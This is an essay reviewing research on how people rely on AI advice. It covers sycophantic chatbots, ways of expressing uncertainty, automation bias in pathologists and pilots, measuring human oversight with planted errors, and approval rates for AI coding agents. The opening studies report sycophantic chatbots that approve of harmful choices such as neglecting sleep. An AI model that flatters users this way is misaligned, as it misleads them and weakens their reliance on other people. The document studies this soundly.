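*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. The longest study had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot in 12 conversations over three weeks. One group talked to the sycophantic chatbot, one to the neutral chatbot and one to a chatbot that challenged them, while a control group had no chatbot. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

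Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The time they spent with other people and their intellectual humility did not measurably change.

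These outcomes concern whom people want to ask and how they feel about the people around them, so they are closer to dependence than to reliance on a particular piece of advice. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot did report stronger intentions to act on its advice, but this does not show that they acted on it. The control group filled in only the first and last surveys, so it cannot show whether weekly satisfaction would have been higher without a chatbot.

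People who used the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not measurably more certain than people who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found earlier may therefore have come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The later results don't refute the earlier ones, because the two teams measured different outcomes.

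It is also unclear how far the results of these experiments can be attributed to the model. All the chatbots in the three-week study ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers made them behave differently through instructions and, for the neutral chatbot, a second step that removed approving language. Any company that puts a model into a product can do the same, so a chatbot may be agreeable because the company deploying it chose to make it so.

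### Wording that expresses doubt

A model's output can also make people rely on it less. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could look elsewhere for information. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A second group saw impersonal wording instead, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The third group saw answers without such phrases, and the fourth had no AI.

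The first-person wording reduced people's confidence in the AI and how often they agreed with it, and increased their accuracy. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects that could be due to chance. The difference between the two wordings could also be due to chance, so we cannot conclude that the first-person wording works better.

Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the AI without asking people to answer first, because they did not expect people to know the answers on their own. But they randomly assigned people to the different wordings, so a difference in agreement between the groups is evidence that the wording changed reliance.

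The phrases could not have helped people work out which answers were wrong, because the AI expressed uncertainty about right and wrong answers alike. They probably made people more doubtful in general, which helped because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right on 95% of the questions, the same phrases might well have made people less accurate.

Other ways of showing uncertainty can have the opposite effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that varied which part of a language model's answer the uncertainty information referred to. When it referred to individual words or parts of words, people agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at detecting its errors. When it referred to the relations that the answer asserted, people clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They also reported relying on the AI more but did not agree with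 it more often, so whether reliance increased depends on whether it is measured by self-report or by agreement.

### Making people think before they accept advice

People who receive the same advice from a model treat it differently, which is the best argument for looking at the person as well as the model. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people usually follow a general impression of how competent the AI is rather than thinking through each recommendation and its explanation.

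Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some had no help. Others immediately saw suggestions and explanations from a simulated AI, and one of these groups was also told how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. Three further groups each faced a different obstacle. One had to click a button to see the suggestion, one had to make their own choice first, and one had to wait 30 seconds. The researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions, because the obstacles interrupt a quick decision and push the person to think.

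The obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion at once, but did not eliminate it. One of them, making a choice first, is the judge-advisor design, which is another reason to suspect that the design itself lowers reliance. On average, the same obstacles helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning motivation to make a mental effort. This is evidence that something about the person matters. But the researchers could not assign people a need for cognition, and those who have more of it may differ in other ways, such as education.

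People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their over-reliance the most. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject those designs. Similarly, a company that trained its chatbot on user ratings might make it more sycophantic.

A milder obstacle is to leave out part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, presumably because people had to work out the rest themselves.

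Factors outside the person also affect reliance. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, how often people accepted wrong answers depended on the explanation, which a designer provides, and on the reward, which an employer usually sets.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Most of those participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

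Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. They counted automation bias when an expert who had been correct without the AI then gave an incorrect estimate that matched the AI's incorrect estimate.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
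| Correct findings reversed after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The reversals make up about 7% of the 560 estimates made with the AI. That is not the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice, because the total includes many estimates on which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The experts also changed 29 incorrect findings to match correct advice. The AI improved their estimates on average, but more of their switches to its side of the 25% line were wrong than right.

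Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made them more severe, but with 19 cases on each side and widely scattered errors, the difference between 19.4 and 27.8 points could easily be chance. The increase in the reliance score is statistically clearer, though the score itself is open to question:

reliance score = |second estimate − first estimate| / (|second estimate − AI's estimate| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

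Like the absolute-value version of the weight of advice, this score is positive even if the expert moves away from the AI's estimate. Experts' estimates probably vary from one week to the next without any advice, and vary more when they have to hurry, which could raise the score even if they ignored the AI. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much of the score was due to this variation.

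Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident in their first estimates. Those who relied on it more were more confident in the estimates they made with it. These are only associations, because experience and confidence were not randomly assigned. They still fit the view that the person matters, because all the experts saw the same AI estimates.

The countdown, on the other hand, comes from outside the pathologist. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in real laboratories the pressure usually comes from the number of cases, which the laboratory largely controls. They also note that time pressure led people to rely on automation more in some earlier experiments and less in others.

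### Accountability, workload and incentives

Supporters of an organisational explanation can argue that an employer controls nearly everything these experiments varied, from the time available to the order in which people see the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that organisations can encourage over-reliance by treating an AI system as authoritative, because this suggests to staff that checking is unnecessary.

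An organisation can also hold people accountable for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000, and a thesis by Wilkins cites their study as evidence that accountability improves performance. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional airline pilots fly simulated flights, making some of them accountable did not significantly change their performance. The researchers found a connection between accountability and performance only afterwards, when they looked at which pilots said they felt accountable.

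*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also describes its results in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable, as does *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. Feeling accountable is different from being made accountable. Conscientiousness may make a pilot both feel more responsible and check the instruments more often. If so, a new rule about responsibility would not make a careless colleague do either. Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little. That would explain why being made accountable helped students but not pilots, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

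The evidence on workload and incentives is stronger. In the complacency experiments of 1993, people monitored poorly only when they also had manual tasks. People accepted an AI's answers far less often when Holstein and colleagues paid them a bonus for solving tasks themselves. The researchers gave everyone the same AI and assigned the bonus at random, so neither the model nor a difference between the people can explain the drop.

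Even so, a timer, a bonus and an instruction from an experimenter are only stand-ins for an organisation. Participants in an online study have no manager or career to worry about, and they can't ask for a lighter workload. Researchers could test real organisations by randomly assigning whole hospitals or departments to different rules, but this is expensive because it requires many of them. Staff in the same hospital influence each other, so a trial of 2,000 radiologists in 20 hospitals would be statistically closer to an experiment with 20 participants than to one with 2,000.

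### When the causes combine

An experiment can identify a cause only among the factors it varies. Skitka compared students with and without an automated aid and found that introducing the aid caused errors of omission. Researchers call this automation bias and treat it as a tendency of the person, but an engineer could cite the same figures as evidence against the aid, and a manager as a reason not to buy it.

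Two causes interact if the effect of one depends on the other. To find out whether they do, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. Suppose they give radiologists either a system that reads scans independently or one that tends to copy the radiologist's finding, and either ten minutes or one minute per scan. These invented figures are the numbers of wrong reports per 100 scans:

| | Ten minutes per scan | One minute per scan |
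|---|---|---|
| Independent system | 20 | 25 |
| System that tends to copy | 25 | 45 |

The copying system adds 5 wrong reports when the radiologists have plenty of time, and hurry adds 5 when the system is independent. Together they add 25, so 15 occur only when both are present. A radiologist with ten minutes may notice her own mistake when she looks again, and an independent system may flag it if she is in a hurry. A hurried radiologist with the copying system has neither check, so the mistake goes into the report.

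In this example, there is no correct way to divide the blame between the model and the hospital. Replacing the system would prevent 20 of the 25 additional errors (80%), and giving the radiologists more time would also prevent 20, so the two shares add up to 160%.

An experiment that also covered the person would need eight groups. Researchers could form them by, for example, giving special training to half of the radiologists in each cell of the table. They should record the radiologists' first answers and what the system would have answered without them, to tell whether the radiologists or the system changed their answers. Some radiologists should also read the scans twice without advice. Such experiments have to be large because, in a design with two factors and equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

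Existing experiments answer only part of this question. Buçinca and colleagues found that the effect of an interface depended on the person's need for cognition. Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective, although the reply they received may have shaped that opinion. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no sign that agreeableness, earlier trust in AI advice or the strength of people's social networks changed the main effects of three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot. In the pathology study, time pressure did not measurably change the AI's effect on accuracy, but 28 people are too few to rule out a modest change.

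None of these experiments varied a model's sycophancy together with workload, pay or accountability. It is therefore unknown whether an agreeable chatbot does more harm to a loan officer who has 30 seconds per application than to one who has ten minutes.

Causes can also influence each other over time. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. If a company trains its next model to keep such users, their preference helps cause the model's behaviour, which may then influence what they expect from a chatbot. An experiment that assigns each person a chatbot at random excludes this loop. Researchers could include part of it by letting a second group choose their chatbot and comparing the two groups after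 several weeks.

### Why an effective remedy does not reveal the cause

Suppose a hospital makes its radiologists wait 30 seconds before they see the system's reading, and they accept fewer wrong readings as a result. The hospital could not conclude from this that the radiologists had been too hasty, because the delay could have the same effect if the original cause was a new version of the system that made more mistakes, or a target for the number of scans per hour. In each case, the delay gives the radiologists time to form their own view.

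The same is true of remedies that change the model. If a company made its chatbot less sycophantic and its users then admitted fault more often, this would show that the chatbot's behaviour can influence them, but not that the model's developer caused the sycophancy. The company's own instructions might have caused it, or users might have encouraged it by rewarding agreement.

A remedy that fails is also weak evidence about the cause. In Skitka's second experiment, training did not reduce errors of omission. The students' inattention could still have caused those errors, since a short lesson may be unable to change it. A joystick task could also have caused them by leaving the students little time to look at the gauges, in which case better training would not have helped.

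A hospital can reasonably choose the remedy that prevents the most errors for its cost without first deciding where the cause lies. The NTSB similarly responded to the Asiana crew's errors with recommendations to organisations. But the hospital should not then treat a remedy's success as evidence of blame. If retraining one radiologist reduces her errors, her file may record her as the cause, even though her colleagues face the same queue of forty scans.

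## How can an organisation tell whether its human checks work?

Most organisations that ask people to check an AI system's output can easily count overrides, the cases in which the final decision differs from the output. In the example of the 100 scans, the radiologist overrides the system on 17 scans, and the system is wrong on 20. A hospital manager might find this reassuring, because the radiologist seems to step in about as often as she should. Her overrides look much worse once the hospital knows the correct answers:

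| System's reading | She accepts it | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (80 scans) | 69 | 11 |
| Wrong (20 scans) | 14 | 6 |

Only 6 of the 17 overrides correct an error. The other 11 replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the hospital gets 75 correct reports instead of the 80 it would get by accepting every reading. Her check is still worth having if the errors she corrects would have done, on average, at least 11/6 (about 1.8) times as much harm as the errors she introduces.

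Another checker who also overrode 17 of these readings could end up with anything from 63 correct reports, if all 17 readings were right, to 97, if all were wrong. Even an override rate of zero might mean that nobody checks the readings or that the system made no mistakes that month.

### Oversight as a detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI system. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the evidence they perceive.

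Measuring either requires two rates:

hit rate = errors overridden / all errors = 6/20 = 30%

false alarm rate = right answers overridden / all right answers = 11/80 = 14%

If the radiologist had picked 17 scans to override at random, both rates would have been about 17%. She can therefore tell errors from right answers to some extent, but not well. The standard formulas turn the two rates into a score for sensitivity (d′) and one for response bias (c):

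d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The radiologist's d′ is −0.52 + 1.09 = 0.57, where 0 would mean she could not tell errors from right answers at all. Her c is 0.81, and a positive value means she is reluctant to override.

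The table compares her with three imaginary checkers of the same 100 readings.

| Checker | d′ | c | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Overrides | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 0.57 | 0.81 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 75 |
| Equally sensitive, less reluctant | 0.57 | 0 | 12 | 31 | 43 | 61 |
| Equally sensitive, more reluctant | 0.57 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 79 |
| More sensitive | 2 | 0.63 | 13 | 4 | 17 | 89 |

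If the manager told the radiologist to override more often, she would correct more errors but change many more right answers to wrong ones. At her present sensitivity, no override rate would give the hospital noticeably more than 80 correct reports. To raise that number, she would have to get better at recognising errors, perhaps with more time or access to the patient's earlier scans. The more sensitive checker gets 89 scans right with the same 17 overrides.

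The formulas for these scores assume that the evidence for an error follows bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test that assumption. A hit rate based on 20 errors is also imprecise. The radiologist caught 6 of the 20, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, for which an organisation first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a bank's standard is that a credit system should approve equally qualified men and women at the same rate. Even a careful loan officer who sees one application at a time has almost no way to detect a violation, because each refusal may look reasonable by itself. The bank would have to compare many decisions to detect it.

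### Planting errors

An organisation can calculate a hit rate only if it knows how many errors there were to find, and it usually doesn't. Airports get round this problem with threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a planted image.

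Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software added an image to 2.9% of bags. In the earlier part of the study, about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year. The number rose because the average hit rate approached its maximum, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. The hit rate may have risen because screeners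 became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in planted-image score. But screeners found a higher share of the planted images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% on planted images may not stop 90% of real threats. Covert tests can produce far worse results. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported that undercover teams got weapons or explosives past US screeners 95% of the time.

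Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, because screeners also rejected bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid. A hit rate alone is a poor basis for rewarding staff, since a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. Some systems solve the lack of false-alarm data by showing stored images of whole bags, some with a threat and some without.

A hospital could adapt the method by occasionally giving its radiologists an old scan with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong reading. Because the scan is old, a missed error would not harm a current patient. The hospital would also need to include old scans with correct readings to measure false alarms. If a radiologist read 40 scans a day and 2.9% of them had a planted error, she would need about 86 working days to see 100. Most hospitals would find it more practical to combine the results of several radiologists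 and judge the checking process as a whole instead of each person.

Planting errors can also change how carefully people check. People tend to miss rare targets, and planting errors makes errors more common, so radiologists might be more watchful during the test than usual. That would help if the hospital planted errors permanently, but a single trial could make the ordinary check look better than it is.

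Planted errors can also show when a check weakens. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate on planted images fell by 2% after ten minutes when their workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. An airport could use such results to decide how often screeners should change position.

An organisation also has to collect the results of its tests. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some airports had failed to report data the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required on how well screeners identified prohibited items. The GAO attributed gaps in the planted-image data to incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. As a result, the TSA could not make full use of its test of screeners.

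In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which test people but take a lot of resources. A checklist can't confirm, for example, that a radiologist would notice a wrong reading.

### Time records, second readings and ignored alerts

Time spent per case is almost as easy to measure as the override rate. A loan officer who approves a ten-page application after four seconds cannot have read it, so a very short time is strong evidence that she did not check. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did check, because she might have left the file open while answering the phone. An organisation that plants errors could also compare the time people spend on wrong and right outputs. If they spend no longer on the wrong ones, they may not be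 noticing anything unusual.

In a blind second reading, another radiologist reads the scan without seeing the system's reading or the first radiologist's report. If a hospital did this only for overrides, where there is already a disagreement, it would find the 11 correct readings in the example that the radiologist wrongly overrode, but none of the 14 errors she accepted. Rereading a random sample of the 83 accepted scans would reveal some of those errors, about one for every six scans reread.

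The second reader makes mistakes too. Suppose she is right on 90% of scans, whether or not the system was right, and reads all 83. She would disagree with about 13 of the 14 wrong readings and 7 of the 69 right ones, so about a third of the disagreements would be her own mistakes. The hospital would need a third opinion or a later test result to settle the disagreements. If some scans are difficult for everyone, she may also repeat the first radiologist's mistakes, and those would not show up as disagreements.

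Hospitals have also published override rates for automated alerts that warn doctors about a prescription. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Such rates could mean that carelessness was widespread or that most of the alerts were useless.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts, and that reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides to be appropriate. Doctors overrode two types of alert at similar rates: about 77% for alerts about allergies and 78% for alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. But reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, and only 12% of the kidney overrides.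 A hospital that tracked only override rates would have treated the two problems as the same, when it needed fewer allergy alerts and more attention to the kidney alerts.

### Policies that rely on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that governments adopted these policies with little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms.

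Some of the guidance treats the override rate as evidence of good oversight, and warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. Green objects that if an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm frequently, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The radiologist's results support part of this objection, since she overrides often enough to look independent, but her overrides make the reports less accurate.

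Green's evidence includes decisions outside the laboratory. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

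The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about the police. A facial recognition match is either correct or not, but judges have to consider matters that the risk score leaves out. An override that looks wrong when judged by the score alone may therefore be defensible. Overrides that depend on race are much harder to defend.

Green also doubts that training or better design can fully solve the problem. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. That is a serious difficulty, but a checker can still improve on a more accurate system. The radiologist's first answers were right on 12 of the 20 scans that the system got wrong, but she abandoned six of those correct answers when she saw the system's readings.

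Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then obtain approval after a public review. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. A planted-error test before adoption could supply some of the evidence that oversight works. If staff missed most of the planted errors, the agency would find out before anyone lost a benefit or went to jail because of a real one.

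### Overseers who absorb the blame

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator is held morally and legally responsible for the failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Cooling water drained through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Early news reports emphasised human error, but managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

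The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a similar problem in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, and American news coverage focused on the pilots.

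Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, and that automation has made flying much safer overall. The argument is about how people assign blame, and it has exceptions. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months establishing the cause, and that the technicians could not see the fault.

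In a case that Green describes, police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, though he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief had chosen to give detectives such an unreliable system. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly warns that organisations should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

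Better measurement could make this problem worse if organisations used it only against individuals. After a missed tumour, a hospital could cite the radiologist's low hit rate on planted errors, even if that rate came from too few cases to be reliable.

### Conditions under which oversight can work

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a reply to the critics by setting out what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk:

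- Causal power: she can change what the system does or prevent its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response.
- Self-control: she can decide to act and carry out her decision. A job so dull that nobody could stay attentive undermines this.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

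Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also enough to make a person morally responsible. This fits Elish's argument. An operator with a misleading instrument panel or no means of intervening does not meet the conditions for effective oversight, and for the same reason does not deserve the full blame.

They find the research on oversight mixed, but less discouraging than Green does. One promising design gives the person a short list of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, the person chooses from the list. On some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from all the answers. Nobody checks the cases the system decides alone, however, so an organisation would still need to audit a sample of them.

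Green himself cites a case in which oversight helped. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm's risk score when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores, which created an accidental version of a planted-error test. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode many of the errors and were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

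In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, the tax authorities combined an AI system for finding possible fraud with human oversight and wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay money, according to HIIG, a German research institute. Both processes involved a person, so having one involved predicts very little about the result.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and meeting the most demanding standard, which is that person and system together do better than either alone. The radiologist detects some errors but does not meet this last standard, because the system does better alone than with the radiologist. They also want organisations to spread oversight across several people. For example,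 a radiologist might correct individual reports while a developer watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy, which is hard to notice one scan at a time.

A hospital that finds a low hit rate can use the four conditions to look for the reason. It can check causal power by following a sample of overrides to see whether they changed the patient's record. To check epistemic access, it can plant errors in scans that radiologists read without a time limit. If they still miss the errors, more time will not help, and they may need better information. Comparing hit rates at the start and end of a shift would help show whether they can stay attentive. Intentions are harder to test, because a radiologist who knows the hospital is planting errors has a reason to look for them that she might not otherwise have.

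## How is reliance measured in conversations, delegated tasks and long-term use?

A hospital can calculate a radiologist's hit rate because each scan comes with one AI reading that is right or wrong, and she either accepts or overrides it. Conversations with chatbots rarely have this structure. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his job. He explains his reasons, the chatbot adds two he had not thought of, and he asks it to draft a resignation letter. A week later he sends a shortened version. He clearly relied on the chatbot to some extent, but he never gave a first answer that a researcher could compare with his final decision.

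Ibrahim and colleagues explain why measures such as the agreement and switch fractions fail in conversations. A conversation has no single decision point, because the user and the chatbot refine the question together, and the chatbot can influence how the user sees a problem long before it recommends anything. Its text may also be only partly right, so the user can accept one sentence and reject the next. For example, a user might find a chatbot's argument for option A convincing but still choose option B. An agreement fraction would count this as no reliance, even if the argument changed how the user carried out option B. Finally, questions such as whether to resign have no known correct answer.

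### What researchers can record in a conversation

One measure Ibrahim and colleagues propose is the edit distance between a user's draft and the final version, meaning the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a figure from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If the man had written his own letter first, this would show how much he changed it after talking to the chatbot. But people often ask for a draft because they don't have one, and a researcher can then only measure how much of the chatbot's text they kept.

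Edit distance also ignores meaning. Suppose a chatbot drafts the sentence "The scan shows no nodule" for a radiologist's report, and she rewrites it in one of two ways:

| Her sentence | Word edits | Normalised distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan shows a nodule | 1 | 0.2 | Opposite |
| No nodule is visible | 5 | 1 | The same |

By this measure, she relied heavily on the draft when she reversed its finding and not at all when she kept it. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose scoring sentences and paragraphs for similarity of meaning, which should measure reliance in the second rewrite more accurately. Neither kind of score shows whether she looked at the scan before accepting the finding.

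They also suggest scoring a chatbot's influence turn by turn, to find out, for example, whether an early suggestion anchors later decisions. They don't specify how to calculate the score. A researcher could ask the man after each turn how likely he is to resign, on a scale from 0 to 10. If his answer rises from 4 to 7 after the chatbot's third message, that message probably influenced him. But the chatbot may have been responding to his complaints and partly repeating his own view. Asking him after every turn might also make him think harder about the decision.

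Verification behaviour is easier to record because researchers can count how often users open a chatbot's sources or ask follow-up questions. Heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the answers are right. But interpreting these counts requires some knowledge of the user. A cardiologist may not need to open a source about blood pressure, while a patient may open it and not understand it. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend controlled studies with planted errors, which can show whether people rely less on wrong answers than on right ones. This method works for factual questions but not for the resignation.

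### When sensible reliance ends badly

For open-ended questions, Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to judge reliance by what happens to the user afterwards. They suggest these definitions:

| | Gets the desired outcome | Does not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the chatbot | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Does not rely on it | No label | Under-reliance, if only relying on it would have worked |

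Suppose 100 people on different days ask a chatbot how to get to an airport. It recommends the train, which gets passengers there in time on 95% of days, compared with 80% for driving. All of them check these figures and take the train, but five miss their flights because of a fallen tree or a broken signal. Under the outcome-based definition, those five over-relied on the chatbot and the other 95 relied on it appropriately, even though all 100 made the same sensible choice with the same information. Fok and Weld's objection to grading reliance by outcome applies here too.

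The definitions also treat over-reliance and under-reliance differently. If snow closes both the railway and the road, a traveller who followed the chatbot's advice to take the train counts as over-reliant, even though she would have missed her flight by car too. A traveller who ignored the advice and drove does not count as under-reliant, because the train would not have helped. Researchers could correct this by counting over-reliance only when the person would have succeeded without the chatbot. But about four of the five unlucky passengers would still count as over-reliant, because they would have arrived on time by car. Nor does the definition count carelessness that happens to end well, such as when someone takes a dose of medicine that a chatbot made up and recovers anyway.

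Ibrahim and colleagues use a different standard elsewhere in the same paper. To find out how often over-reliance appears in 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, they used three language models to search for cases where people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The passengers who checked the train's record would not count as over-relying by that standard, regardless of what happened to the train.

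Outcomes are more useful for comparing groups than for judging individuals. If researchers randomly gave half of 2,000 travellers access to the chatbot and more of that half caught their flights, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend waiting days or weeks before measuring the results of advice, which makes sense for advice about resigning. Someone would still have to decide which result counts, because if the man only wanted reassurance, a sycophantic chatbot would give him the outcome he wanted.

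### Permissions, approvals and interruptions

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. People rely on an agent by letting it act, so researchers can study which actions users permit, which of the agent's requests they approve and when they interrupt it. Much of the detailed data for 2026 comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concerns its own coding agent, Claude Code.

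By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time they may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the company calls "approval fatigue". This agreement rate could come from attentive users of an agent that rarely asks for anything unwise, or from users who click without reading. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know how long each request stayed on the screen, whether the user opened the proposed change, and how many of the requests deserved a refusal.

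Approval rates also depend on which requests reach the user. Suppose an agent requests a programmer's approval for 90 routine actions and 10 risky ones. She approves all the routine actions and half of the risky ones, for an approval rate of 95%. She then gives the agent standing permission for routine actions, so it requests approval only for risky ones. If she approves five of another 10 risky actions, her approval rate falls to 50%. She treats risky actions as she did before and no longer reviews routine ones, but the lower rate makes her look more cautious.

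Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

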